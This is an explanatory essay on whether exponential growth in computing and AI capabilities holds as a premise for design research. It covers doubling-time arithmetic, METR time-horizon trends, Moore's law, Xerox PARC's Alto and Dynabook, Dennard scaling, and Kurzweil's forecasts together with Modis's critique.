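# Exponential growth in AI capabilities as a premise for design research, and whether the growth holds

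## The premise of exponential progress and how researchers use it

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor over equal periods of time. Several measures of computing technology have grown in roughly this way for decades. The best known is the number of transistors on a microchip, which doubles about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Some designers and technology researchers plan their work on the premise that such growth will continue. They reason that a project begun today will reach its users years from now, when computers will be much more powerful, so it makes sense to design it for those later computers.

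AI companies also work from this premise. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Jess Yan describes product work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as work "on the AI exponential", and says the team tries to foresee how its interfaces can "flex for the next wave of model and task evolution".

### How exponential growth works

Let x0 stand for the size of a quantity today and T for its doubling time, the period in which it doubles. Its size after a time t is then

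x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T)

After one doubling time, the exponent equals 1 and the quantity has doubled. After two it has quadrupled, and after ten it is 1,024 times its starting value. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that each doubling adds as much as all of the earlier history, which is why exponential growth looks slow for a long while and then explosive.

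On an ordinary graph the curve shoots upward and gives the eye little to judge by. Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides helps:

log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/T

This is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Researchers therefore plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If the line bends, the doubling time is changing.

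An upward bend means super-exponential growth, in which the doubling time itself gets shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for one measure of what AI models can do at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or growth of 3.3, 3.9 and 6.5 times a year. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, there are about 18 doublings in five years, compared with between eight and nine at a constant doubling time. The formula gives infinity after 70 months, so no real quantity can follow such a curve for long.

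Logistic growth bends the other way. A logistic curve, also known as an S-curve or sigmoid, starts out close to exponential, slows at an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling K:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r sets the early growth rate, and m is the date of the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half of K. The early part of this curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, which is a problem for planners. For example, a quantity might double every seven months at first and have a ceiling at 100 times its present level. After one year it would have grown 3.2-fold, compared with 3.3-fold for a true exponential, and after two years 9.8-fold, compared with 10.8-fold. Ordinary measurement error could hide either gap. After five years the logistic quantity would be 79 times its starting level, and the exponential one 380 times.

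Researchers disagree about whether real data show exponential growth or an S-shaped curve. According to *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017), the computer scientists P. J. Denning and T. G. Lewis concluded that a logistic curve describes growth like Moore's law better than an exponential does. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to measurements of AI capabilities that others read as exponential, and found that the inflection point had already passed.

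### Design research and its lead times

Design research is research done by designing, building and studying artefacts and how people use them. The term is used loosely. *Demystifying "Design Research"*, by Trygve Faste and Haakon Faste, divides it into four activities: conventional research, the planning of research, the study of how designers work, and "research through design", in which designers make things and count what they learn in the making as knowledge. Research through design is common in human-computer interaction, the field that studies and designs the ways people use computers. Fallman notes in *Why Research-oriented Design Isn't Design-oriented Research* that researchers in this field mostly build prototypes to give their ideas for new technology a concrete shape, rather than study existing technology.

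Strategic design research guides long-range choices of what to build, as opposed to improving a current product, and its lead times are long. *HCI 2020*, a later panel on the record of a forum held near Seville in March 2007, recounts that the forum met to set an agenda for human-computer interaction over the next decade and beyond. The resulting book, written by 45 people, had the year 2020 in its title. Thirteen years at the pace of Moore's law is six and a half doublings, or about 90-fold growth. In Make4all's *Why study the future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jennifer Mankoff complained that so much research took a near-term view, and wrote that work meant to matter in 10, 15 or 20 years ought to take change into account. She meant social, political and environmental change as well as faster computers, and recommended forecasting several possible futures, since nobody can know which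 one will come.

Others base their argument on the growth rate itself. The speaker in *The Future is Not What it Used to Be*, a talk advertised by the University of British Columbia, promised to convince researchers in human-computer interaction that they were "dramatically underestimating" the coming change in computing power and should rethink how they work. Calleo, Casoni and Celaschi (2023) argue more broadly in *Strategic use of Design Fiction in Technology Innovation Management* that technological trends are now exponential while human minds evolved to interpret linear change, and that organisations that keep planning for linear change will keep making errors.

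The size of those errors depends on the doubling time. Suppose a planner forecasts five years ahead by adding last year's gain five times. If the quantity doubles every two years, the planner expects it to reach about 2.5 times its present level, while the exponential formula gives 5.7 times. That is a large error, though a product might survive it. If the quantity doubles every seven months, the planner expects 4.5 times the present level, while the formula gives 380 times.

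### The planning argument

The reasoning behind the premise has four steps:

1. A capability doubles every T months.
2. A project takes L months before it matters to anyone.
3. In L months the capability goes through L/T doublings.
4. The designers should therefore plan for 2^(L/T) times today's capability.

For a five-year project, L is 60 months. Under Moore's law, the doubling time is 24 months. For AI, the usual figure comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper also from METR, reported that the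 model capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A third, hypothetical doubling time of 3.6 months, about half of METR's 7 months, will show how a faster pace would change the plan.

| Doubling time T | Doublings in five years | Growth factor | Growth factor if T is 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.5 | about 6 | about 5 |
| 7 months | 8.6 | about 380 | about 220 |
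| 3.6 months (supposed) | 16.7 | about 100,000 | about 36,000 |

Nearly everything in the plan depends on T, the doubling time. If the designers overrate today's capability by a factor of two, their target is too high by the same factor. But T is in the exponent, so a small error in it compounds with every doubling, and the last column shows that the effect grows as the doubling time shrinks. The project's length is also in the exponent, but designers usually have a fair idea of it and can change it. They have to take T from somebody's measurements. Even for Moore's law, sources disagree. Some give 18 months and others 24, which over five years is the difference between a tenfold and a sixfold gain.

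The growth factors are easier to picture as tasks. In early 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Multiplying that by 6 gives less than two weeks of one person's full-time work, multiplying it by 380 gives more than two years, and multiplying it by 100,000 gives about 600 years. A designer would hardly treat these as versions of one product, because the first calls for a tool that someone checks every week or so and the last for something closer to an institution.

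Even forecasters who follow these measurements closely can misjudge T. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a prediction Ajeya Cotra made on January 14, 2026, that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the figure in case recent progress was faster than the trend. By early March, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. A planner who wants to estimate T from the latest data points has to rely on estimates this uncertain.

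The same formula also bears on when to start. In a half-joking paper, a group of astronomers at the University of Arizona, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a scientist with a fixed budget and a long calculation should buy a computer now and when it would pay to go to the beach first. Let N be the number of months the calculation would take on today's machine. If the scientist waits s months and then buys a faster one, and speed doubles every 18 months, the calculation ends after

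s + N · 2^(−s/18)

months. Waiting adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The sum is smallest when s = c · ln(N/c), where c = 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. For any calculation shorter than 26 months this gives a negative wait, so the scientist should start at once. For a longer one, waiting wins. A 60-month calculation would finish soonest after a wait of about 22 months, and would then be done in month 48, a year ahead of a colleague who had started immediately. The threshold is always 1.44 times the doubling time, so it too moves with T: at 24 months it rises from 26 months to about 35.

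Researchers cited the rule when considering what computers to build. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a 2001 thesis on the vibrations of stars, repeats it in a discussion of the project's next machine. Processor speeds had quadrupled in the short time since the project finished its own parallel computer, and 16 newer processors on as few as four boards could have matched the whole machine.

Design researchers who accept the premise draw a different conclusion from the same arithmetic. They start now and design for the capabilities they expect AI to have later. Waiting to run a calculation delays the answer but doesn't change it, whereas a design project exists for what people learn by building and trying things, and they learn nothing about users while they wait. Starting now is riskier in one way, because designers commit to a guess about future capabilities, while an astronomer who waits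 can examine the new computer before buying it.

### Three questions for the premise

The quality of that guess depends on whether the measured quantity is growing exponentially, whether the growth will continue for as long as the project needs, and whether it leads to something people can use.

It matters which quantity a growth claim measures. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications* reports that the number of transistors on a chip was still following Moore's law in 2017, but the number in a single processor had stopped rising usefully around 2005. Anyone whose software needed one fast processor was therefore relying on a trend that had ended. With AI, the confusion more often comes from wording. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes a seven-month doubling as systems becoming "over three times more capable each year", but the quantity that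 triples is the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete with 80% success. That may be a sensible meaning for "capable", but the designer of a tutoring program needs to know whether the tutoring has improved threefold.

Hardly anyone thinks exponential growth can continue forever. *Simulations* (2012), which works through the same wait-or-compute calculation as the Arizona astronomers, warns that Moore's law is "not a law but an extrapolation" that will eventually fail. Reeves (2013), in *Building the Future with Envisioning*, objects that designers treat it as a law of nature when it is a target that manufacturers set themselves and work to meet. On this view, a trend lasts as long as companies keep paying for it, so a forecast that ignores their reasons for paying omits the trend's cause. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) lists what might stop the AI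 trend, including shortages of power and water and a downturn in the financial markets. It also gives the optimists' reply that AI may come to improve itself and so keep the curve steep. A planner only needs to know whether the trend will hold for the length of a project, so a ceiling ten years away doesn't affect a five-year project.

The premise helps least in judging usefulness, because nothing in the formula refers to people. In *Designers in silico*, Xiaojun Bi finds it puzzling that the progress of Moore's law never brought an equivalent change in user interfaces. The mouse and hypertext date from the 1960s, and push buttons and the QWERTY layout date from the 19th century. Calleo and colleagues emphasize exponential trends, but they also say that a technology's impact depends on its surroundings as well as its level of development. A technology may have little effect if the infrastructure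 to run it is scarce, if its use violates shared ethical norms, or if a competitor has become the industry standard.

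## Moore's law and the computers designed at Xerox PARC

Moore's law, an exponential trend that has shaped much long-range design work, began as an observation about manufacturing costs. In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, chips that carry many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975.

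### Moore's two forecasts

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the number of components per chip at which each component cost least to make. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect will ruin the whole chip, so the cost per component is lowest at some intermediate number. Moore put that number at 50 for 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

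Moore returned to the forecast in 1975, by which time he had co-founded Intel. Complexity had indeed doubled about once a year. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth since 1959 into its causes:

| Cause of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer circuits and devices | about 100 | 6.7 |
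| All three together | about 65,000 | 16 |

The third cause had contributed most, but the newest memory chips left so little space unused that Moore expected at most another factor of four from it. After that, growth would depend on larger chips and finer lines alone, so he forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since those two causes had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Extending the 1965 line would have given a forecast of roughly 1,000-fold growth over the next ten years, compared with 32-fold at the slower rate.

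Ray Kurzweil later generalised Moore's law to other computing technologies, but Moore made his forecasts about chips, and chip makers organised their work around them. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" for companies, and finds the praise odd because Moore revised the forecast after ten years. In the 1960s one firm might do everything from design to packaging. According to slides from the Japanese industry association JEITA (2004), the work later spread across specialised suppliers, who had to coordinate each new generation of chips. Only the largest firms tried to do this work internally, and the others used Moore's law as a shared target.

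US companies wrote the target down in 1992. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) describes how the Semiconductor Industry Association agreed on performance targets, milestones and a shared path for research. According to the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*, the smallest features on a chip were projected to shrink from 0.5 micrometres in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007, while the number of logic gates rose from 300,000 to 20 million, doubling about every 30 months.

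The industry sometimes moved faster than planned. The National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) recounts that chip makers disliked a proposal to skip a generation and reach one-gigabit memories by 2000, but met that goal anyway by releasing each generation sooner. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* dates the first international roadmap to 1998 and says it covered up to 15 years ahead. Designers could now look up in a published document what chips to expect. Reeves was right that Moore's law was a target, but a target may be safer to plan on than a trend alone when a whole industry is paying to meet it.

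### The Dynabook

Alan Kay first read Moore's article in 1965 while helping to debug a supercomputer the size of a room. In *The Early History Of Smalltalk*, Kay recalls that the article made little impression on him. He thought of it again in 1967, when he was a graduate student at the University of Utah helping to design a small desktop machine. For the first time, he imagined the room-sized computer on a desk.

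The number of users struck Kay as much as the size of the machines. The world had at most a few thousand mainframes, and each application had at most a few thousand trained users. If millions of people had their own machines, programmers could not anticipate what each person needed, so users would have to make or adapt many of their tools themselves. Kay therefore began to think about programming languages and screen interfaces for people with no training.

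In the summer of 1968 Alan Kay saw an early flat-panel display, one inch square, and used Moore's law to estimate when the desktop machine's circuits would fit on the back of such a screen. His answer was the late 1970s or early 1980s. Later that year he visited Seymour Papert's group, which was teaching children to program, and decided that the machine should be for children too. He made a cardboard model of a notebook computer and poured lead pellets into it to see how light it would have to be.

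By 1972 Kay was working at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which Xerox had set up two years before. In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages*, Kay (1972) called the notebook the Dynabook and gave it a target price of $500, about the price of a colour television. He reasoned from the trend in memory prices. Memory then cost one cent a bit, and a newly announced chip looked likely to bring that down to 0.35 cents. Even at the lower price, the 131,072 bits he wanted would have cost about $460.

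Kay had noticed that packaged chips of all kinds tended towards a price of $12 to $14, because most of the cost came from testing and packaging. He therefore estimated the cost of the Dynabook's electronics by counting chips instead of bits. If memory chips had twice the newly announced capacity, the Dynabook would need 21 chips, which would cost $294 at $14 each. He conceded that the figure had "very little credibility" and that nobody had yet made the flat, low-power screen he needed. In *Afterword*, a commentary from 41 years later, Kay explains that he wrote the paper mostly to explore what services such a computer should offer.

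### The Alto

The Arizona astronomers advised waiting for a faster machine to run a long calculation, but Kay and his colleagues at PARC paid extra to have one early. In *The Alto and Ethernet System*, Lampson (2006) calls this principle a "time machine", meaning that researchers build at high cost what will later be cheap and use it every day. The falling price of memory made this reasonable. According to *A discussion of the origins of PARC's Alto system*, the Alto's memory cost $7,000 in 1972, and its engineer, Charles Thacker, accurately predicted that the same amount would cost $35 by the early 1980s. A 200-fold fall in ten years means the price halved about every 16 months.

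In *Why Alto*, a memo dated December 19, 1972, Butler Lampson asked for 10 to 30 Altos at about $10,500 each. That was cheap enough to give one to every member of the laboratory, which had spent about twice as much per person on its shared computer. Lampson presented the Alto as a test of the laboratory's theories about cheap, powerful personal computers. If the theories were right, the Alto would demonstrate them, and if they were wrong, the researchers could find out why. Thacker had already begun building the machine in November, and the first Alto ran in April 1973.

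| | Dynabook, as planned in 1972 | Alto, as built from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Notebook, 9 by 12 inches, under 4 pounds | Desk-sized system with monitor, keyboard and mouse |
| Screen | Flat panel, about 1,024 by 1,024 points | Monitor, 606 by 808 points |
| Memory | 16 kilobytes | 128 kilobytes |
| Storage | Tape holding about 1 million characters | 2.5-megabyte disk |
| Price | $500 to buy | about $12,000 to make |

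Accounts of the Alto's cost differ. The Computer History Museum's *Xerox Alto* also gives $12,000 for the first one and suggests that a commercial version might have sold for $40,000. Kay (1978), in *a brief summary of my thoughts about Xerox's future in the info-biz*, implies that Xerox was paying more than $20,000 a machine, since he describes a $20,000 Hewlett-Packard computer as cheaper. The Hewlett-Packard machine had newer memory chips but was two to five times less efficient than the Alto at many important tasks, partly because it moved 16 bits to or from memory at a time while the Alto moved 32. Kay's group had designed the Alto's hardware with its software already in mind, which made more difference than better memory chips.

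Xerox eventually built about 2,000 Altos. PARC's researchers used them to develop overlapping windows, animation and music systems, and text editors that showed a page as it would print. Larry Tesler tested one editor on many people, which Kay says was almost unheard of at the time. Nobody could have derived these discoveries about computer use from chip prices.

Some of what they learned was discouraging. Twelve-year-olds wrote impressive programs, including a painting tool, but Kay came to think he had been more excited by the successes than by the difficulties. The children came from Palo Alto schools, "hardly an average background". In 1974 he taught 20 adults who weren't programmers, and they learned the basics faster than the children had. But when one of them proposed a small program that would work like a card file, none of them could write it, even after Kay showed them how. Kay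 counted 17 non-obvious ideas in his own solution. He concluded that most people would need years to learn this kind of design, as they do to learn to write well, a difficulty that faster chips could not remove.

The researchers also missed some uses. Lampson (2004) says PARC foresaw a computer on every desk "since we knew Moore's law". But its researchers used their own prototypes every day, which taught them mostly about their own needs. They had little use for spreadsheets, so they didn't build them. They also failed to foresee how important the software industry would become.

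Xerox did not turn its early start into a popular computer either. In 1976 it decided against selling a cheaper desktop version of the Alto. Its Star office system went on sale in 1981 for $16,500, according to the chip-design software company Cadence. Lampson says the researchers had urged the product group to build something simpler and cheaper. Apple's Macintosh followed in 1984 at about $2,500, lower by a factor of 6.6. Cadence attributes the drop to a couple more cycles of Moore's law, but three years at a two-year doubling time gives only a factor of 2.8, and the Macintosh was also a much more modest machine than the Star.

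In 1968 Kay expected a Dynabook, a notebook computer, within about a decade, but it took longer. In 1992 he was writing on a five-pound notebook computer that sold for under $700 by the end of that year. He judged that it exceeded the Dynabook in quantity but was "not quite there yet" in quality. Chip density had grown roughly as forecast, but the Dynabook also depended on screens, company decisions and teaching people to program, which had not followed a similar curve.

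Lampson estimated that by 2004 a personal computer had about 10,000 times the capacity and speed of an Alto. That means power doubled about every 28 months over three decades, which is close to Moore's revised rate. But the newer computer did less than 100 times as much, because much of the extra power went into better-looking screens, compatibility with older software, and getting products to market sooner.

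### Ubiquitous computing and the future that had already arrived

Kay had used falling costs to give one person one powerful machine, but PARC's second attempt to design from the trend led to almost the opposite design. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser, who headed PARC's computer science laboratory, proposed "ubiquitous computing", which would spread the same computing power over hundreds of cheap devices in a room, so well fitted to their surroundings that people would stop noticing them.

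Weiser's group built computers in three sizes: tabs a few inches across, pads the size of a sheet of paper, and boards the size of a blackboard. Weiser noted that processors had reached a million instructions per second in 1986 and had doubled in speed every year since. He anticipated a single chip running a billion operations per second inside a thin, light display. As with the Alto, his laboratory built the devices before they were economical to study what people did with them.

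The hardware forecast was sound. *Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2007), by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, then at Intel, and the computer scientist Paul Dourish, examines what researchers did with it. Bell and Dourish found that researchers were still describing ubiquitous computing as imminent more than a decade after Weiser's article. Nearly half the papers at the field's main conference in the early 2000s described it this way. Bell and Dourish argued that ubiquitous computing had already arrived, in forms that few researchers recognised as their own subject. They pointed to South Korea, which had dense broadband and heavy mobile phone use, and to Singapore, where the government had made networked technology national policy.

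Bell and Dourish thought that always designing for the near future was harmful because it made the way people use technology today look obsolete and hardly worth studying. It also let researchers assume that awkward problems, such as patchy networks and incompatible equipment, would be gone by the time their designs were ready. Bell and Dourish thought this messiness was permanent, because every generation of infrastructure is built on top of an older one and people in different places use it differently. They wanted researchers to study the ubiquitous computing that already existed.

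Evidence from two countries and a count of conference papers can't show that the field would have produced better designs by following this advice. The Alto also suggests that building ahead of the market can be productive. But its builders wrote, printed and programmed on it every day for years, so they were studying present use as well as designing for the future.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

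Until the early 2000s, designers who planned on Moore's law got chips that had more transistors with each generation and also ran faster without running hotter. This was possible because shrinking a circuit allows it to run at a higher speed for the same power per unit area, as Moore had mentioned in 1965. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for shrinking circuits this way, now known as Dennard scaling.

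The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

P = C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move for each volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed, or how many times per second the chip can take a step. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor k. Capacitance falls by k and V² by k², while the shorter distances allow the clock to run k times faster. Power per transistor therefore falls by k². Each transistor also takes up k² less area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. With k at 1.4, a new generation has twice as many transistors in the same space, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat.

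The supply voltage could not keep falling because transistors leak a little current even when switched off. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, engineers must also lower its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on. Leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by a tenth of a volt or less. By the mid-2000s, leakage accounted for a large share of a chip's power, and supply voltages settled near one volt. At a fixed voltage, a 1.4-fold shrink with a faster clock leaves the power per transistor unchanged but doubles the number of transistors in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles in a single generation.

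Manufacturers responded by holding the clock speed down. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap projected speeds of about 11.5 gigahertz for 2010 and nearly 29 for 2016. According to Cadence, clock speeds stopped rising in about 2006, and ordinary PC processors still ran at around 3 gigahertz long afterwards. The fastest desktop chips now reach about 6 in short bursts. The 2001 forecasters had combined transistor counts and clock speeds, which had always risen together, but transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds stopped.

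Chip makers spent the extra transistors on more cores, which are separate processors on one chip. A program written as a single sequence of steps runs no faster on eight cores than on one. Programmers had to divide the work into parts that could run at the same time, and prevent those parts from overwriting each other's data. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, limits what they can gain. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, the speed-up is

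1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, eight cores run it 4.7 times as fast as one core, and 64 cores run it 8.8 times as fast. The speed-up can never reach 10 times, however many cores are added. Graphics and neural networks divide well, so they kept benefiting from each new generation of chips, but developers of much everyday software, which doesn't divide well, no longer got an automatic speed-up.

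### The price of each doubling

Chip density kept rising, but sustaining that growth took more and more research. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the increase in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They treated Moore's law as steady growth of about 35% a year, and estimated research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, maintaining that growth took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year, so the research effort needed to double chip density had itself doubled about every ten years.

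The result depends on measuring progress in doublings. A doubling added a few thousand transistors to a chip in 1971 and billions in 2014, so if progress is measured in transistors added, a researcher in 2014 contributed far more than one in 1971. But planners who work from a doubling time also count doublings, so the result is a warning to them. Smooth exponential growth in output may depend on exponential growth in spending, and a chart of output alone won't show when the money is running short.

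The companies behind the international semiconductor roadmap stopped publishing it in its old form in 2016. *Looking to the Future*, a news report on the final edition, links the change to a shift in how semiconductors were used, and describes a broader successor covering devices and systems. According to doc.surf's *Moore's law*, in September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang considered Moore's law dead, while Intel's Pat Gelsinger held the opposite view.

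Both positions have some support in the chips of 2025 and 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production on its 2-nanometre process in late 2025, two years after the main version of its 3-nanometre process. (These names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.) TSMC advertises a density gain of about 15%, compared with the 100% expected under Moore's law. But growth in the number of transistors per product has stayed much closer to Moore's law. *Looking to the Future* gives 15 billion for Nvidia's P100 processor of 2016, and Nvidia's Rubin processor, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is 22 times as many in ten years, or a doubling every 27 months.

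Separating the causes of the growth, as Moore did in 1975, changes the comparison. Rubin joins two very large chips in one package, with a combined area of roughly 1,600 square millimetres. Density rose only about 8.5-fold, a doubling every 39 months, and the rest of the growth came from using more silicon. AI companies take this approach further by buying more chips, which raises their training compute much faster than the chips themselves improve. But buyers pay for the extra silicon, whereas Moore's original forecast was about making each component cheaper.

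## Kurzweil's law and futures methods in design research

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thought that people who plan around Moore's law need not worry about chips ceasing to improve, because some other technology would take over. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presented Moore's law as the latest part of a trend that began before electronics, and he developed the argument in a 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Researchers in human-computer interaction later took up his claim that people underestimate exponential growth, but they paired it with a very different way of forecasting.

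### How the law works

Kurzweil starts from positive feedback. People use each generation of technology to make the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that contain the current ones, so every improvement speeds up those that follow. People also spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, which adds a second source of growth.

No single technology can grow exponentially for long. Kurzweil calls a particular approach, such as shrinking transistors on a flat chip, a "paradigm", and he agrees that each one follows an S-curve. But he argues that when one levels off, engineers switch to another with room to grow, so the overall trend continues. His evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. It plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on each, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five paradigms: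 electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law covers.

Growth in the chart also gets faster. By Kurzweil's figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He explains the acceleration with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that people add to W in proportion to the computing power they have:

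V = a · W

dW/dt = b · V

Together these give dW/dt = ab · W, so both quantities grow exponentially. Kurzweil then lets total spending on computing grow exponentially too, at a rate k:

dW/dt = ab · e^(kt) · W

Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth, and it is an extreme case of super-exponential growth. The formula he fitted to the 49 machines has the same shape:

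calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 · 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

By this formula the doubling time was about four years in 1900 and a little over 14 months in 2000, and it should have fallen to 11 months by 2023.

Kurzweil extends the law beyond computers to DNA sequencing, communications and technology in general. He says the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Steady doubling would give closer to 15,000 years, but he expects the doubling to speed up. The claim about overall progress is much harder to test than the one about computers, because progress in general has no unit of measurement, while computer speed and price are easy to look up.

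### The forecasts and what happened

To turn computing speeds into forecasts about intelligence, Kurzweil estimated how many calculations a brain can perform per second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16. He admitted that the estimate might be badly wrong but thought it hardly mattered, because if computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the forecast date by only about three years.

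| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Displays in glasses and contact lenses write directly onto the retina, and computers "disappear" | 2009 | Missed |
| A supercomputer matches one brain | 2010 | Two or three years late |
| Computers read documents and model what they have read | 2010s | Roughly right |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Slower, but not clearly over |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | About 2023 | Missed by a factor of 30 or more |
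| AI can do everything a human can | 2029 | Not yet due |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of 1,000 brains | 2030 | Not yet due, and unlikely |

The supercomputer forecast was fairly accurate. The fastest machines passed 2 × 10^16 operations per second in theoretical speed in 2012 and in measured speed in 2013.

Cheap computers fell further behind Kurzweil's forecast. In October 2022 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,599, or a little over $900 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, and about 660 trillion on the 8-bit numbers that are often precise enough for neural networks. Kurzweil had forecast 20,000 trillion, so the card fell short by a factor of about 240 at 32 bits and 30 at 8 bits. The 8-bit comparison is probably fairer, since Kurzweil assumed that neural-network calculations would be cheaper than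 ordinary ones.

Kurzweil's formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. From that figure to the 2022 card, computing power per dollar doubled every 15 to 18 months. It therefore grew more or less exponentially for another two decades, even after clock speeds stopped rising, and a planner who had assumed steady growth would have done well. But the doubling time did not shrink, so on this evidence Kurzweil's distinctive claim that growth would keep getting faster was wrong.

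Forecasts about how people would live with computers were less accurate. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil expected eyeglass displays in 2009 to offer full-immersion virtual reality, with fast wireless connections at all times. Fast wireless connections did arrive, but people used them on phones. His forecast about reading was more accurate. By about 2020, language models trained on a large share of the text on the internet could answer questions about a passage and summarise it.

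Kurzweil's best-known forecasts can't be checked yet. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects AI to manage "everything" a person can do by 2029, and expects people to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045, when they merge with machines. He calls this merger the Singularity, after the point where a mathematical function goes to infinity, although he concedes that real growth rates would stay finite. The 2029 forecast looked outlandish in 2001. It looks much less so now that AI models can complete software tasks that take a person a full working day, but "everything" also includes physical work and many jobs that nobody has measured in this way.

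The overall score for Kurzweil's forecasts depends heavily on who does the scoring. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to rate the same book's forecasts for 2019, and they judged about two thirds of them false or mostly false. Because the two sets of forecasts differ, the comparison doesn't directly test Kurzweil's scoring. Still, many of the forecasts were vague enough for a lenient reader and a strict one to disagree.

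### Modis on milestones and limits

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, objected to both the data and the exponential curve behind Kurzweil's law. In 2002 he published an analysis of 13 lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, such as the first cells and the first tools. A logistic curve fitted the data better than an exponential one, and it implied that the pace of change had already peaked. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil charted 15 lists, most of them from Modis's collection, and read them as proof of acceleration.

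Modis returned to the subject in 2006 in a review, *The Singularity Myth*, which criticised Kurzweil's handling of the data. Any list of milestones depends on who chooses them. A modern author will probably count the telephone, the computer and the internet separately, but may cover several hundred thousand years of improving stone tools in one entry. Events then seem to cluster near the present whether or not change has sped up.

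Kurzweil replied in the book that he had used 15 lists by different people and that they all showed the same trend. This addresses the suspicion that he chose milestones to suit his argument, but it doesn't rule out a bias shared by everyone who compiled the lists. Modis has the stronger case here, but the same problem weakens his own argument, because he fitted his logistic curve to much the same lists. About 20 years after his first article, he added that an exponential trend should have produced five new milestones since then, and that he could see none. That count also depends on who chooses the milestones, since many people would now include language models.

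The data on computers are better, but they don't fully support Kurzweil either. The economist William Nordhaus measured the performance of computing devices since the 19th century and reported in 2007 a major break in the trend around the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil's formula has growth accelerating smoothly from 1900.

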